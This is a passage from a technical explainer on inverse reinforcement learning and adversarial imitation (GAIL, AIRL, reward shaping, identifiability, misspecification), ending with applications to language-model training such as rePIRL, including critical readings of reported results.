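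At GAIL's optimum, the policy produces every state-action pair as often as the expert does. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every pair, and the reward is log 2, or 0.69, whatever the agent does. AIRL's discriminator also outputs ½ at its optimum, but its formula contains π(a|s), so f has to equal log π_E(a|s) to produce that value. GAIL's discriminator has no such term, so its output does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. *f-IRL* (2020) gives this as the reason GAIL and two related methods cannot recover a reward function.

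### GAIL's main experiment

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the true cost. They kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. The table gives six of the tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The smallest set had 4 demonstrations and the largest had 25, except for Reacher (4 and 18) and Humanoid (80 and 240).

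| Task | Cloning, smallest set | GAIL, smallest set | Cloning, largest set | GAIL, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | -0.04 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Reacher | 0.82 | -0.61 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

GAIL was far better than behavioural cloning on the five locomotion tasks when demonstrations were scarce. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, cloning was better, and GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than random actions. Adding a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score there to 0.28, compared with 0.82 for cloning.

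The test probably favoured GAIL, because Ho and Ermon kept only one step in 20 from each demonstration. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that this subsampling makes imitation harder, and reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories.

GAIL also needed many simulator steps, 25 million on most of the locomotion tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, which is about as many as TRPO needs to learn from the true reward. Guided cost learning used only about 9,000 steps on a real robot to learn to place a plate in a rack. The tasks are very different, but Ho and Ermon note that guided cost learning needs less data because it fits a model of the dynamics, as long as a linear model is accurate enough at each time step.

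### A family of divergences

These methods can be written in a common form using occupancy measures. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), AIRL minimises the KL divergence D(ρ_π‖ρ_E), GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and behavioural cloning minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the expert first. Cloning's direction makes a policy with limited flexibility spread over all the demonstrated behaviour, as in the obstacle example, while AIRL's and GAIL's divergences put more weight on avoiding what the expert never does. Each divergence implies a reward for the policy, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives AIRL's as log(ρ_E/ρ_π), up to a constant. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that AIRL's reward differs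 subtly from the one in the standard adversarial derivation.

### Reusing old samples without weights

GAIL needs so many interactions with the environment partly because it trains only on samples from the newest policy. Kostrikov and colleagues instead stored every step and trained both the discriminator and the policy on random draws from the store. They used TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from old data. Their method, discriminator-actor-critic, needed on average about a tenth as many interactions as GAIL.

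The stored steps come from many earlier policies, so the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of them instead of with the current policy. One could correct for this by giving each stored step the weight ρ_π(s, a)/ρ_R(s, a), where ρ_R is the step's frequency in the store. Guided cost learning can weight whole trajectories because the probability of every action is known, but there is no formula for how often a policy visits a particular state. Kostrikov and colleagues note that these frequencies are hard to estimate and that the weights could make the updates very noisy. They found that the algorithm works well without the weights.

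Omitting the weights introduces a bias. Suppose the expert and the current policy both take the muddy branch at the first fork 10% of the time, but earlier policies took it more often, so 30% of the stored samples at that fork take it. The policy already matches the expert, so the log-odds for both branches should be zero, but the best discriminator gives log(0.1/0.3) = -1.10 for the muddy branch and log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 for the clean one. This makes the policy avoid mud more than the expert does. The bias fades as newer samples fill the store, which may explain why it did little harm.

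Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminators of AIRL and GAN-GCL on samples from the previous 20 rounds, but for a different reason. A reward fitted only to the newest policy can lose the corrections made for earlier policies, and a new policy may then be unable to learn from that reward. Guided cost learning had a similar problem in the pouring task.

### Rewards with a fixed sign

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that some of GAIL's apparent success came from the sign of its reward. The reward -log(1 - D) is never negative. Many simulated episodes end early if the robot falls, and implementations usually assume that the reward is zero from then on. Each additional step therefore adds reward, so the agent learns to stay upright even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert.

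They tested this on Hopper, a one-legged robot, by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5. Every step then earned the same reward, 0.69, so the policy received no information from the demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. GAIL matched the expert on Hopper in Ho and Ermon's tests, so its discriminator must have contributed something, but a moderately good score on such a task is weak evidence of imitation.

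If the expert finishes a task quickly, a positive reward encourages the agent to waste time. In an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of both the expert's steps and the policy's, so the discriminator's output D is ½ and the reward is 0.69. Moves to the goal make up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the policy's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves back, so the reward for that step is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so the reward favors the detour.

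Some implementations use log D instead, which is never positive and has the opposite effect. If D is ½ at every step, an agent that stays upright for 1,000 steps gets a total reward of about −693, while one that falls after ten steps gets about −7. AIRL's log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily classifies the untrained policy's steps correctly, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

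To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues continued each finished episode in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. This reward is high when the expert tries to finish quickly and low when the expert tries to stay upright. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, using 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. A policy trained on -log(1 - D) without the learned absorbing reward failed completely, while their method, discriminator-actor-critic, learned the task quickly.

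AIRL's usual loss leaves out the absorbing state, so AIRL cannot learn a reward for that state. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks where every episode has the same length, which avoids the problem.

### Adversarial imitation and behavioural cloning since 2021

The demonstrations in Fu and colleagues' and Ho and Ermon's benchmarks came from trained policies, not people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, using both kinds of demonstration. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms tested only on artificial data may perform poorly with human data. GAIL's and AIRL's scores on standard benchmarks therefore may not predict how well they would learn from human experts.

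Cloning does not always match the expert, even with more data. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested it on a board game in which players hit a ball with pegs. A policy cloned from 80,000 steps of human play learned to follow the ball, but its peg tended to end up against the walls because the policy had not learned how to recover after a collision. With artificial demonstrations, increasing the data from 80,000 to 5 million steps did not clearly improve the score, which stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's. This gap is small, roughly one goal in 67 episodes, and the network's size may also have limited the score, since it had only two layers of 64 units.

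In theory, adversarial methods do not learn at a faster rate than cloning. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε in deterministic systems and 1/ε² in random ones, consistent with earlier results for cloning. Cloning searches over policies, while the paper's adversarial method searches over rewards and also learns the dynamics. Adversarial training should therefore help most when the expert's reward is much simpler than its policy.

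*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives standard bounds on how far an imitator's total reward can fall below the expert's, for rewards between -1 and 1. For a single agent, the shortfall is at most ε_BC/(1 - γ)², where ε_BC is the average difference between the imitator's and the expert's action probabilities in states that the expert visits. It is also at most ε_ρ/(1 - γ), where ε_ρ is the total difference between their occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 10,000 and 100. An adversarial method has the smaller multiplier, but it has to interact with the environment to make ε_ρ small, whereas cloning can reduce ε_BC using the demonstrations alone.

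Bergerault and colleagues describe games with several agents in which the imitators reproduce the experts' occupancy measure exactly, but an opponent can still exploit them by moving the game into states that the experts never visited. The demonstrations contain no information about how to act in those states, so neither cloning nor adversarial training can learn it.

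## What the learned reward does and does not identify

A policy learned from demonstrations is specific to the environment where it was trained. People usually want the reward as well so they can use it elsewhere, such as on a different robot or in a building with a different layout. But many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well in one environment and lead to different behaviour in another.

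### Potential shaping

One source of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so the total reward over an infinite episode changes only by -Φ of the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy stays the same. Fu and colleagues take this result from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, which also showed that no other kind of term added to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

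Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also leaves the policy of an agent with an entropy bonus unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy but changes how often such an agent makes mistakes, which is why the lapses in the field example could reveal the size of θ.

Suppose a solar-powered robot moves between a sunny room and a dark room. From either room, a green button takes it to the sunny room and a red button takes it to the dark one. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins in the sunny room and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 1 for the sunny room and 0 for the dark room.

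| Room | Button | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark | Green | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sunny | Red | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Sunny | Green | 1 | -0.1 | 0.9 |

The shaped reward is 0.9 for pressing green and 0 for pressing red, whichever room the robot is in. Both this and the true reward make green the best choice. But if an electrician swaps the wires so that green leads to the dark room, the true reward makes red the best choice. A robot trained on the shaped reward would still press green and end up in the dark room.

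The basic version of AIRL would also learn this reward. An agent with the true reward and an entropy bonus presses green 71% of the time, and the logarithms of its action probabilities are -0.34 for green and -1.24 for red. These equal the shaped rewards minus 1.24.

### AIRL's state-only reward

Fu and colleagues addressed the problem by splitting the function inside AIRL's discriminator into two learned parts:

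f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) - h(s)

The function g is the reward, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

In the two rooms, f must equal the log-probabilities -0.34 and -1.24. Pressing green instead of red raises f by 0.9, and only γh(s′) can produce this change, so h must be 1 higher for the sunny room. For a given button, f is the same in both rooms. Since -h(s) is 1 lower in the sunny room, g must be 1 higher there. The learned g therefore rewards being in the sunny room and remains correct after the electrician's visit.

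Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are "decomposable".
- Training reaches the global optimum.

They also proved a converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all possible dynamics can depend only on the state.

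To define decomposability, call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links also chain together, so if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. To see why this matters, suppose two state-only rewards r and r′ produce the same policy. They must then differ by shaping, so

r′(s) - r(s) = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

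The left side doesn't depend on the action, so Φ must have the same value for every state that can follow s. If all states are linked, Φ is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

Gleave and Toyer give a simple case that fails the test, a checkerboard grid where every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. Each move changes the colour, so cells are linked only to others of the same colour. A bonus for standing on black cells adds the same total to every path from a given start, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. If a later environment lets the agent stay where it is, an agent with this bonus may stop on a black cell. Adding a "stay" action to the original grid would link all the cells and remove the ambiguity.

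Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated robots and Atari games do.

### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the learned reward produced optimal behaviour after the transition probabilities changed. A reward that could also depend on the action produced behaviour only slightly better than random under the new transitions.

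They then used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall left a gap on one side during training and on the other during testing. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, then had to move with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. For each method that learned a reward, they trained a new policy on that reward in the altered environment. GAIL has no usable reward, so they transferred its policy directly.

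*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated both tests, comparing its own method with AIRL. The table takes the AIRL scores from that paper and the scores for the other methods from Fu and colleagues.

| What was transferred | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | -29.9 | -58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | -40.2 | -44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | -41.8 | -43.4 |
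| AIRL, state-action reward | -19.3 | 46.1 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | -8.1 | 175.5 |

Fu and colleagues reported that a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 on the disabled ant, only 41% of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. Still, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, a gait that did not appear in any demonstration. This is good evidence that the learned reward captured something about moving forward.

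The experiments do not isolate the effect of removing shaping. In the control tasks, g was linear while h was a neural network, so g's simplicity may also have helped. GAN-GCL did no better with a state-only reward, but it had already failed to learn well in the original environments.

Some reported transfer scores test the learned policy rather than the learned reward. *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to policies made of several sub-policies, moved trained policies to altered ants without retraining them. AIRL's policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg and -11.6 on an ant with legs twice as long, while policies trained on the true reward scored 335.4 and 142.9.

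However, a state-only reward can't represent preferences about actions, such as a dislike of effort. On the ordinary Half-Cheetah task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The drop was much smaller on the ordinary Ant task, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3.

### The 2024 re-examination of AIRL

Later attempts at transfer were less successful. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trains AIRL on stored data to reduce the number of interactions, reports that its learned reward could not retrain an ant with altered legs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL causes such failures. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which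 trains on data from the newest policy.

The experiments used five pairs of environments, three with mazes and two with ants. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. When the reward was learned with PPO, a new policy trained on it with SAC came close to the performance of SAC with the true reward in all five pairs. Rewards saved at several points over the last million steps worked about equally well, so the success did not depend on exactly when training stopped within that period.

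In their theoretical explanation, the reward learned with SAC contains an extra term, the expected log-probability of the next action, which depends on the policy and therefore on the old dynamics. The term appears because their proof assumes that the expert maximises only reward while the learner also maximises entropy. If both maximise entropy, as in Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the term cancels. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a wrong model of the expert causes harm than that SAC itself is defective.

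Zhang, Liu and colleagues also proposed to replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. If I is the identity matrix and there are n states, the condition is

rank(P - I) = n - 1

They argue that when γ is close to 1, this makes Φ constant. They give a three-state example where decomposability holds but their condition fails. The outer two states are impossible to leave, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability ⅓.

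In the example, P does not contain enough information because it is identical in the following two cases. If the middle state offers three actions, one for each destination, the earlier argument applies, so all three potentials must be equal and the reward can be recovered even though the rank condition fails. If every action leads to the same probability distribution over the three destinations, we cannot infer from the agent's choices which state it prefers.

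The condition can also hold when the reward cannot be recovered. On the checkerboard, an agent that sometimes makes every available move can get from any cell to any other, so P - I has rank n - 1, but the bonus for black cells is still undetectable. A correct condition has to compare the actions available in each state. The reward is determined up to a constant only if, for every non-constant potential, there is some state where the potential's expected next value depends on the action.

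*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) calls the rank condition necessary and sufficient, which these examples contradict. It also examines how often the condition holds when the transition probabilities are unknown, by drawing each row of the transition matrix P uniformly at random. For n states, exactly one singular value of P - I is then zero and the others differ from 1 by at most about n^(-1/4), or 0.1 for 10,000 states, so the condition almost always holds in this model. But such a matrix allows a jump from any state to any other in one step, while a robot can only reach nearby positions. The result therefore doesn't show that rewards usually transfer between physical environments, although the paper's advice to learn the reward with PPO may still be sound.

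### Random dynamics and causal entropy

Random dynamics cause a separate problem, seen earlier in Gleave and Toyer's example of the risky shortcut. The safe route ends at a reward of 1, and the shortcut ends at 1 or -100 with equal chance, but under the trajectory model, nearly every attempt at the shortcut succeeds.

The error comes from the order of two operations. The trajectory model takes the exponential of each outcome's reward before averaging, so it values the shortcut at

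log(½ exp(1) + ½ exp(-100)) = 0.31

This is only log 2, or about 0.69, less than the safe route, as if the agent could give up that much reward to guarantee a good outcome. The actual average reward is -49.5.

The maximum causal entropy model corrects this by averaging over outcomes first and applying the exponential only to the agent's choices:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) and the policy depend on Q(s, a) in the same way as before. With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to only one next state, so the two models are the same.

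The choice of model can change the inferred reward considerably. Suppose the penalty for a failed shortcut is unknown, and the demonstrator takes the shortcut in 10% of episodes and fails in half of those. Under the causal entropy model, the log-odds of taking the shortcut, log(0.1/0.9) = -2.20, must equal the difference in expected reward, which gives a reward of -3.39 for failure. The trajectory model fits the data best with a reward of -0.85, because it attributes the rarity of failures partly to the agent's choice.

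Suppose the safe route becomes slower and its reward falls to -0.5. With a failure reward of -0.85, the shortcut is worth 0.08 on average and looks better than the safe route. With a failure reward of -3.39, the shortcut is worth -1.20 on average and the agent should avoid it.

The correction makes the computation harder. A trajectory's probability is no longer a simple function of its total reward, so computing its importance weight requires the soft values of the states along the way, as well as the reward and the policy's action probabilities. In a finite episode, soft value iteration, the backward pass used for small, known worlds, can still compute these values, but it now has to cover every possible outcome of each action at every time step.

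For 10,000 states, 4 actions, 10 possible outcomes per action and 100 steps, one pass takes about 40 million multiplications, which a computer can do quickly. Gleave and Toyer note that for endless episodes, the iteration converges if γ is below 1. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so reducing it a thousandfold at γ = 0.99 takes up to about 690 sweeps. For problems as large as the robot arm, or with unknown transition probabilities, one has to learn approximate soft values from samples, which adds error.

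AIRL still has this difficulty, even though it classifies single steps. Gleave and Toyer point out that, with random dynamics, two actions taken in state s can lead to the same next state s′ but have different soft advantages. A function of s and s′ alone, such as g(s) + γh(s′) - h(s), cannot match both advantages.

### What a complete policy can determine

Even if one knew the expert's exact action probabilities in every state, and the causal entropy model were correct, the reward would remain ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the ambiguity completely. Rearranging the definitions of Q, V and π gives

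r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) - γ E[V(s′)]

The policy determines the first term but not V. They proved that replacing V with any function of the state gives another reward that explains the policy, and that no other rewards explain it. With S states and A actions, the reward has SA unknown values, but the policy provides only S(A - 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free value for each state. In the two-room example, the policy provides two independent probabilities for four unknown rewards.

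Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this kind of analysis to several types of data and several uses of the reward. They allow the reward to depend on the outcome of a step as well as on the action, which adds another ambiguity because behaviour depends only on the average reward over the possible outcomes. In the last example, rewards of 1 for a successful shortcut and -3.39 for a failed one average -1.20, but so do rewards of 10 and -12.39. If repairs raise the success rate to 90%, the shortcut is worth 0.56 under the first pair, less than the safe route's original reward of 1, and 7.76 under the second.

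Ambiguity in the learned reward doesn't matter if all the rewards consistent with the data lead to the same policy in the environment where someone will use them.

These theorems assume unlimited data. With finitely many demonstrations, the policy is also unknown in states the expert never visited. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) reports that rewards learned with maximum-entropy methods overfit the demonstrations and give poor guidance elsewhere. Its alternative adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations.

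### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

Inferring a person's goals requires an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied what happens when this assumption is wrong. They call a model robust to a particular error if a learner making that error still infers a reward equivalent to the true one for choosing policies.

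They proved that a model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator has essentially no robustness to error in that assumption. Another common model assumes Boltzmann rationality, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its ordinary long-term value. It is robust as long as the demonstrator's most probable actions are always the optimal ones. The maximum causal entropy model is robust to a wrong estimate of how noisy the demonstrator is, since this only rescales the reward. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

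The discount factor matters because people are often impatient. Suppose someone chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 in ten days, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per day. The later reward is then worth 1.05 today, so the person chooses it about 51% of the time. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 would infer that the later reward is 1.16 instead of 3. A patient assistant acting on this estimate would give up the later reward for anything worth more than 1.05 today, although a patient person with the true reward would demand at least 2.71.

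An impatient person who values the later reward at 3 and a patient one who values it at 1.16 behave identically, so more observations of the same choice would not show which description is right. Deciding that requires other evidence, such as what the person says on reflection or how they choose between different delays. It also requires a judgement about whether impatience is a mistake to correct or part of what the person wants.

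A learner who doesn't know about a constraint has the wrong dynamics. Suppose the expert in the field has the fitted θ of 1.43, but a fence closes route A. The expert then takes B, C and D with the usual relative probabilities and crosses 1.27 muddy cells on average. A learner who knows about the fence recovers 1.43. One who thinks all four routes are open infers a θ of 0.18 and concludes that the expert hardly minds mud. After the fence comes down, an agent with this estimate would still cross 1.27 muddy cells on average, while the expert would cross 0.3.

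The same mistake is easy to make with people. Someone who takes a slow bus because they can't afford a taxi may appear not to care about time, and someone who buys whatever a small shop stocks may appear to like it. The entropy term doesn't correct for this, because it allows only for random errors, while constraints and biases push behaviour in a consistent direction.

### Reducing the ambiguity

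Observing the same person in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that demonstrations for one reward can determine it up to a constant if they come from two sufficiently different environments or are made under two different discount factors.

In the two-room example with the original wiring, the agent presses green 71% of the time, which fits both a preference for the sunny room and a preference for the green button. After the wires are swapped, an agent that wants sunlight presses red 71% of the time. Only one reward explains both sets of probabilities, apart from the constant. It makes the sunny room worth 1 more than the dark one and doesn't depend on which button the agent presses. Unlike AIRL's theorem, this argument doesn't assume that the reward depends only on the state.

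A second environment can also show that the learner's model is wrong. In the field, a learner who doesn't know about the fence infers a θ of 0.18 before the fence comes down and 1.43 afterwards. No fixed θ explains the behavior in both cases, so at least one of the learner's assumptions must be wrong, though the two estimates don't show which.

Demonstrations from several experts can also help identify the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank condition for when demonstrations from experts with different discount factors or environments determine the reward. It also shows that the data can sometimes be enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment even if the reward remains ambiguous. The experts must share a reward, which is plausible for several trained operators of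 one machine but less so for people with different tastes.

Gleave and Toyer suggest also asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, which can avoid the ambiguity but takes more effort from the user. In the two rooms, someone could compare pressing red in the sunny room with pressing green in the dark room. The true rewards are 1 and 0, while the shaped rewards are 0 and 0.9, so a single honest answer could distinguish the two reward functions. This works only if the person judges each step by itself. Someone who also considers where each button leads might favour the green button, and the answer would again depend on the dynamics as well as the reward.

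The remaining option is to keep only the policy, as Finn and colleagues recommended for difficult tasks. This avoids failures like that of the re-optimised pouring policy, which scored 34%, but the policy inherits the demonstrator's biases and constraints. If the expert's demonstrations come from the fenced field, a copied policy will keep taking muddy routes after route A opens.

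## Applying the method to language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, the response is a trajectory, and the language model is the sampling policy. A demonstration is a response written by a person or a stronger model. Each prompt x has its own partition function Z(x), which sums exp(r) over every possible response. (Work on language models uses the reward r, which is -c.)

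Language models meet two conditions that often don't hold in robotics. First, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so each choice of token leads to exactly one next state. The trajectory model therefore doesn't favour risky choices that happen to turn out well. Second, the language model outputs a probability for every token, so a program can calculate q(τ) exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the trajectory.

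The method is hard to apply to language models because responses are long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. Dynamic programming can't shorten the sum over these responses, because different beginnings never lead to the same state. If the mismatch at each token were the same as the mismatch per step in the earlier two-action example, the mean squared normalised weight would be about 10^17 after 1,000 tokens.

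### Why learn a reward at all

The standard way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for language models. It raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. The model's next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, so the probabilities of whole responses also sum to one. If the reward of a response τ is defined as its log-probability, log π(τ), then the partition function Z is 1 for any parameters, and fine-tuning fits a maximum-entropy model without having to estimate Z.

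If the reward is flexible enough, learning it separately leads to the same optimum as training the policy directly, so a separate reward is useful only if it has some other advantage. It may be simpler than the policy, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. It can also score the model's own mistakes.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives another reason. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps z before its answer a, but many datasets contain only answers. The likelihood of an answer is then the sum of π(a, z) over every possible z, which is again intractable. Reinforcement learning with a reward that scores only the answer avoids this sum and can find useful steps.

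Earlier work kept closer to fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a method called IQLearn, which has no separate reward model. Its loss for each demonstrated token is

-log π(a|s) + λ[V(s) + log π(a|s) - γV(s′)]²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the policy and its soft value function V, so the second term penalises large implied rewards. The offline version uses only expert text and does not need samples or importance weights. On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, Wulfmeier and colleagues found slightly better task performance and more varied responses than with fine-tuning.

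### How rePIRL works

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, applied guided cost learning's importance weights to language models. They wanted a process reward model, which scores every token of a solution instead of only the final answer. With φ as the parameters of the reward, the objective to maximise is

(mean of r_φ(τ) over expert solutions) - log E_π[exp(r_φ(τ))/π(τ)]

This is guided cost learning's loss with the sign reversed. The policy maximises its expected reward plus an entropy bonus. Each round has four steps:

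1. Sample four solutions to each problem from the current language model.
2. Check the final answers. Add the correct solutions to the expert data, and keep the failed ones as policy samples.
3. Update the reward, giving each failed solution the weight exp(r_φ(τ))/π(τ).
4. Update the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for the other solutions to the same problem.

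The reward in the last step is based mostly on the correctness of the answer. The process reward has a relative weight of only 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the model.

To prevent overflow, Wu and colleagues compute the logarithm of each weight, r_φ(τ) - log π(τ), and normalise the weights with a softmax across the mini-batch. The softmax doesn't change the relative sizes of the weights, so their variance remains. They also average the reward over a solution's tokens in the loss to discourage the policy from exploiting the reward.

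The weights can easily concentrate on one solution. During training on maths, one model's entropy fell from about 0.80 per token to 0.11. Suppose two failed solutions have the same total reward, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 1,100. Even at the lower entropy, the longer one is typically less probable by a factor of exp(11), so its weight is about 60,000 times as large. The weights would even out if the policy matched the model defined by the reward, but the policy learns mainly to give correct answers, and its entropy bonus has a coefficient of only 0.001.

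The softmax also combines solutions to different problems, although each problem has its own partition function. A problem with long or improbable solutions can therefore receive most of the weight in a batch. Wu and colleagues report no effective sample sizes, so it's hard to tell how many solutions influence each update.

Leaving correct solutions out of the policy samples also departs from maximum likelihood. No sample then resembles a good expert solution, so the reward of expert solutions can rise without limit, as route A's did in the field when the batch left it out. A very small learning rate and a limit of two passes over the data probably keep the reward from growing too large.

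### rePIRL's results

Wu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 7,000 maths problems and then on 7,000 coding problems. A larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote four expert solutions to each problem. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, measured from one deterministic answer per problem. PRIME is a method that learns process rewards from the correctness of final answers.

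| Method | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO with answer checks only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLOO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column, and it also beat three other baselines. But its lead over plain RLOO is modest. For the 3B model on maths it is 1.8 points, although the text of the paper gives 2.8. About three quarters of that lead comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where a difference of 6.7 points amounts to two problems out of 30. When Wu and colleagues instead averaged 16 random answers per problem, rePIRL's lead over the best of the two strong baselines they retested was 0.7 points for the 3B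 model and 1.0 for the 4B model.

The ablations suggest that the answer checks account for much of the gain. When correct solutions from the policy no longer counted as expert data, the 3B model's maths average fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as RLOO's. Halving the reward model's size lowered the average almost as much, to 31.8. The choice of policy algorithm mattered less, since adding the learned reward raised the average by about two points with each of three algorithms. Expert solutions from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, worked about as well as Claude's.

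Wu and colleagues also compared importance weighting with making more policy updates between reward updates, and weighting did better on all the maths tasks. They concluded that the weighting is necessary. A test that removed the weights and changed nothing else would be more convincing. Training the 3B model on maths took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 for RLOO.

### Importance weights and policy-gradient ratios

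rePIRL uses a second kind of probability ratio when it updates the policy. A policy-gradient algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of responses, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. For each token, the algorithm computes

π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

The ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is 1 before the first update. If an update raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the ratio becomes 1.1. Proximal policy optimisation and related algorithms limit the ratio's influence by clipping it, and Wu and colleagues use the common range of 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio moves outside this range in the direction the update favours, the token no longer contributes to the gradient.

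The clipped ratio corrects for samples drawn from an older version of the policy and doesn't contain the learned reward. The weight exp(r_φ(τ))/π(τ) corrects for the difference between the current policy and the distribution that the reward defines, so it is needed even when the samples come from the current policy. Its average estimates the partition function Z. The weight covers the whole response, whereas the clipped ratios apply to one token at a time and so don't multiply into very large numbers. A paper that mentions importance sampling for language models may therefore not involve estimating a partition function.

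### Methods without importance weights

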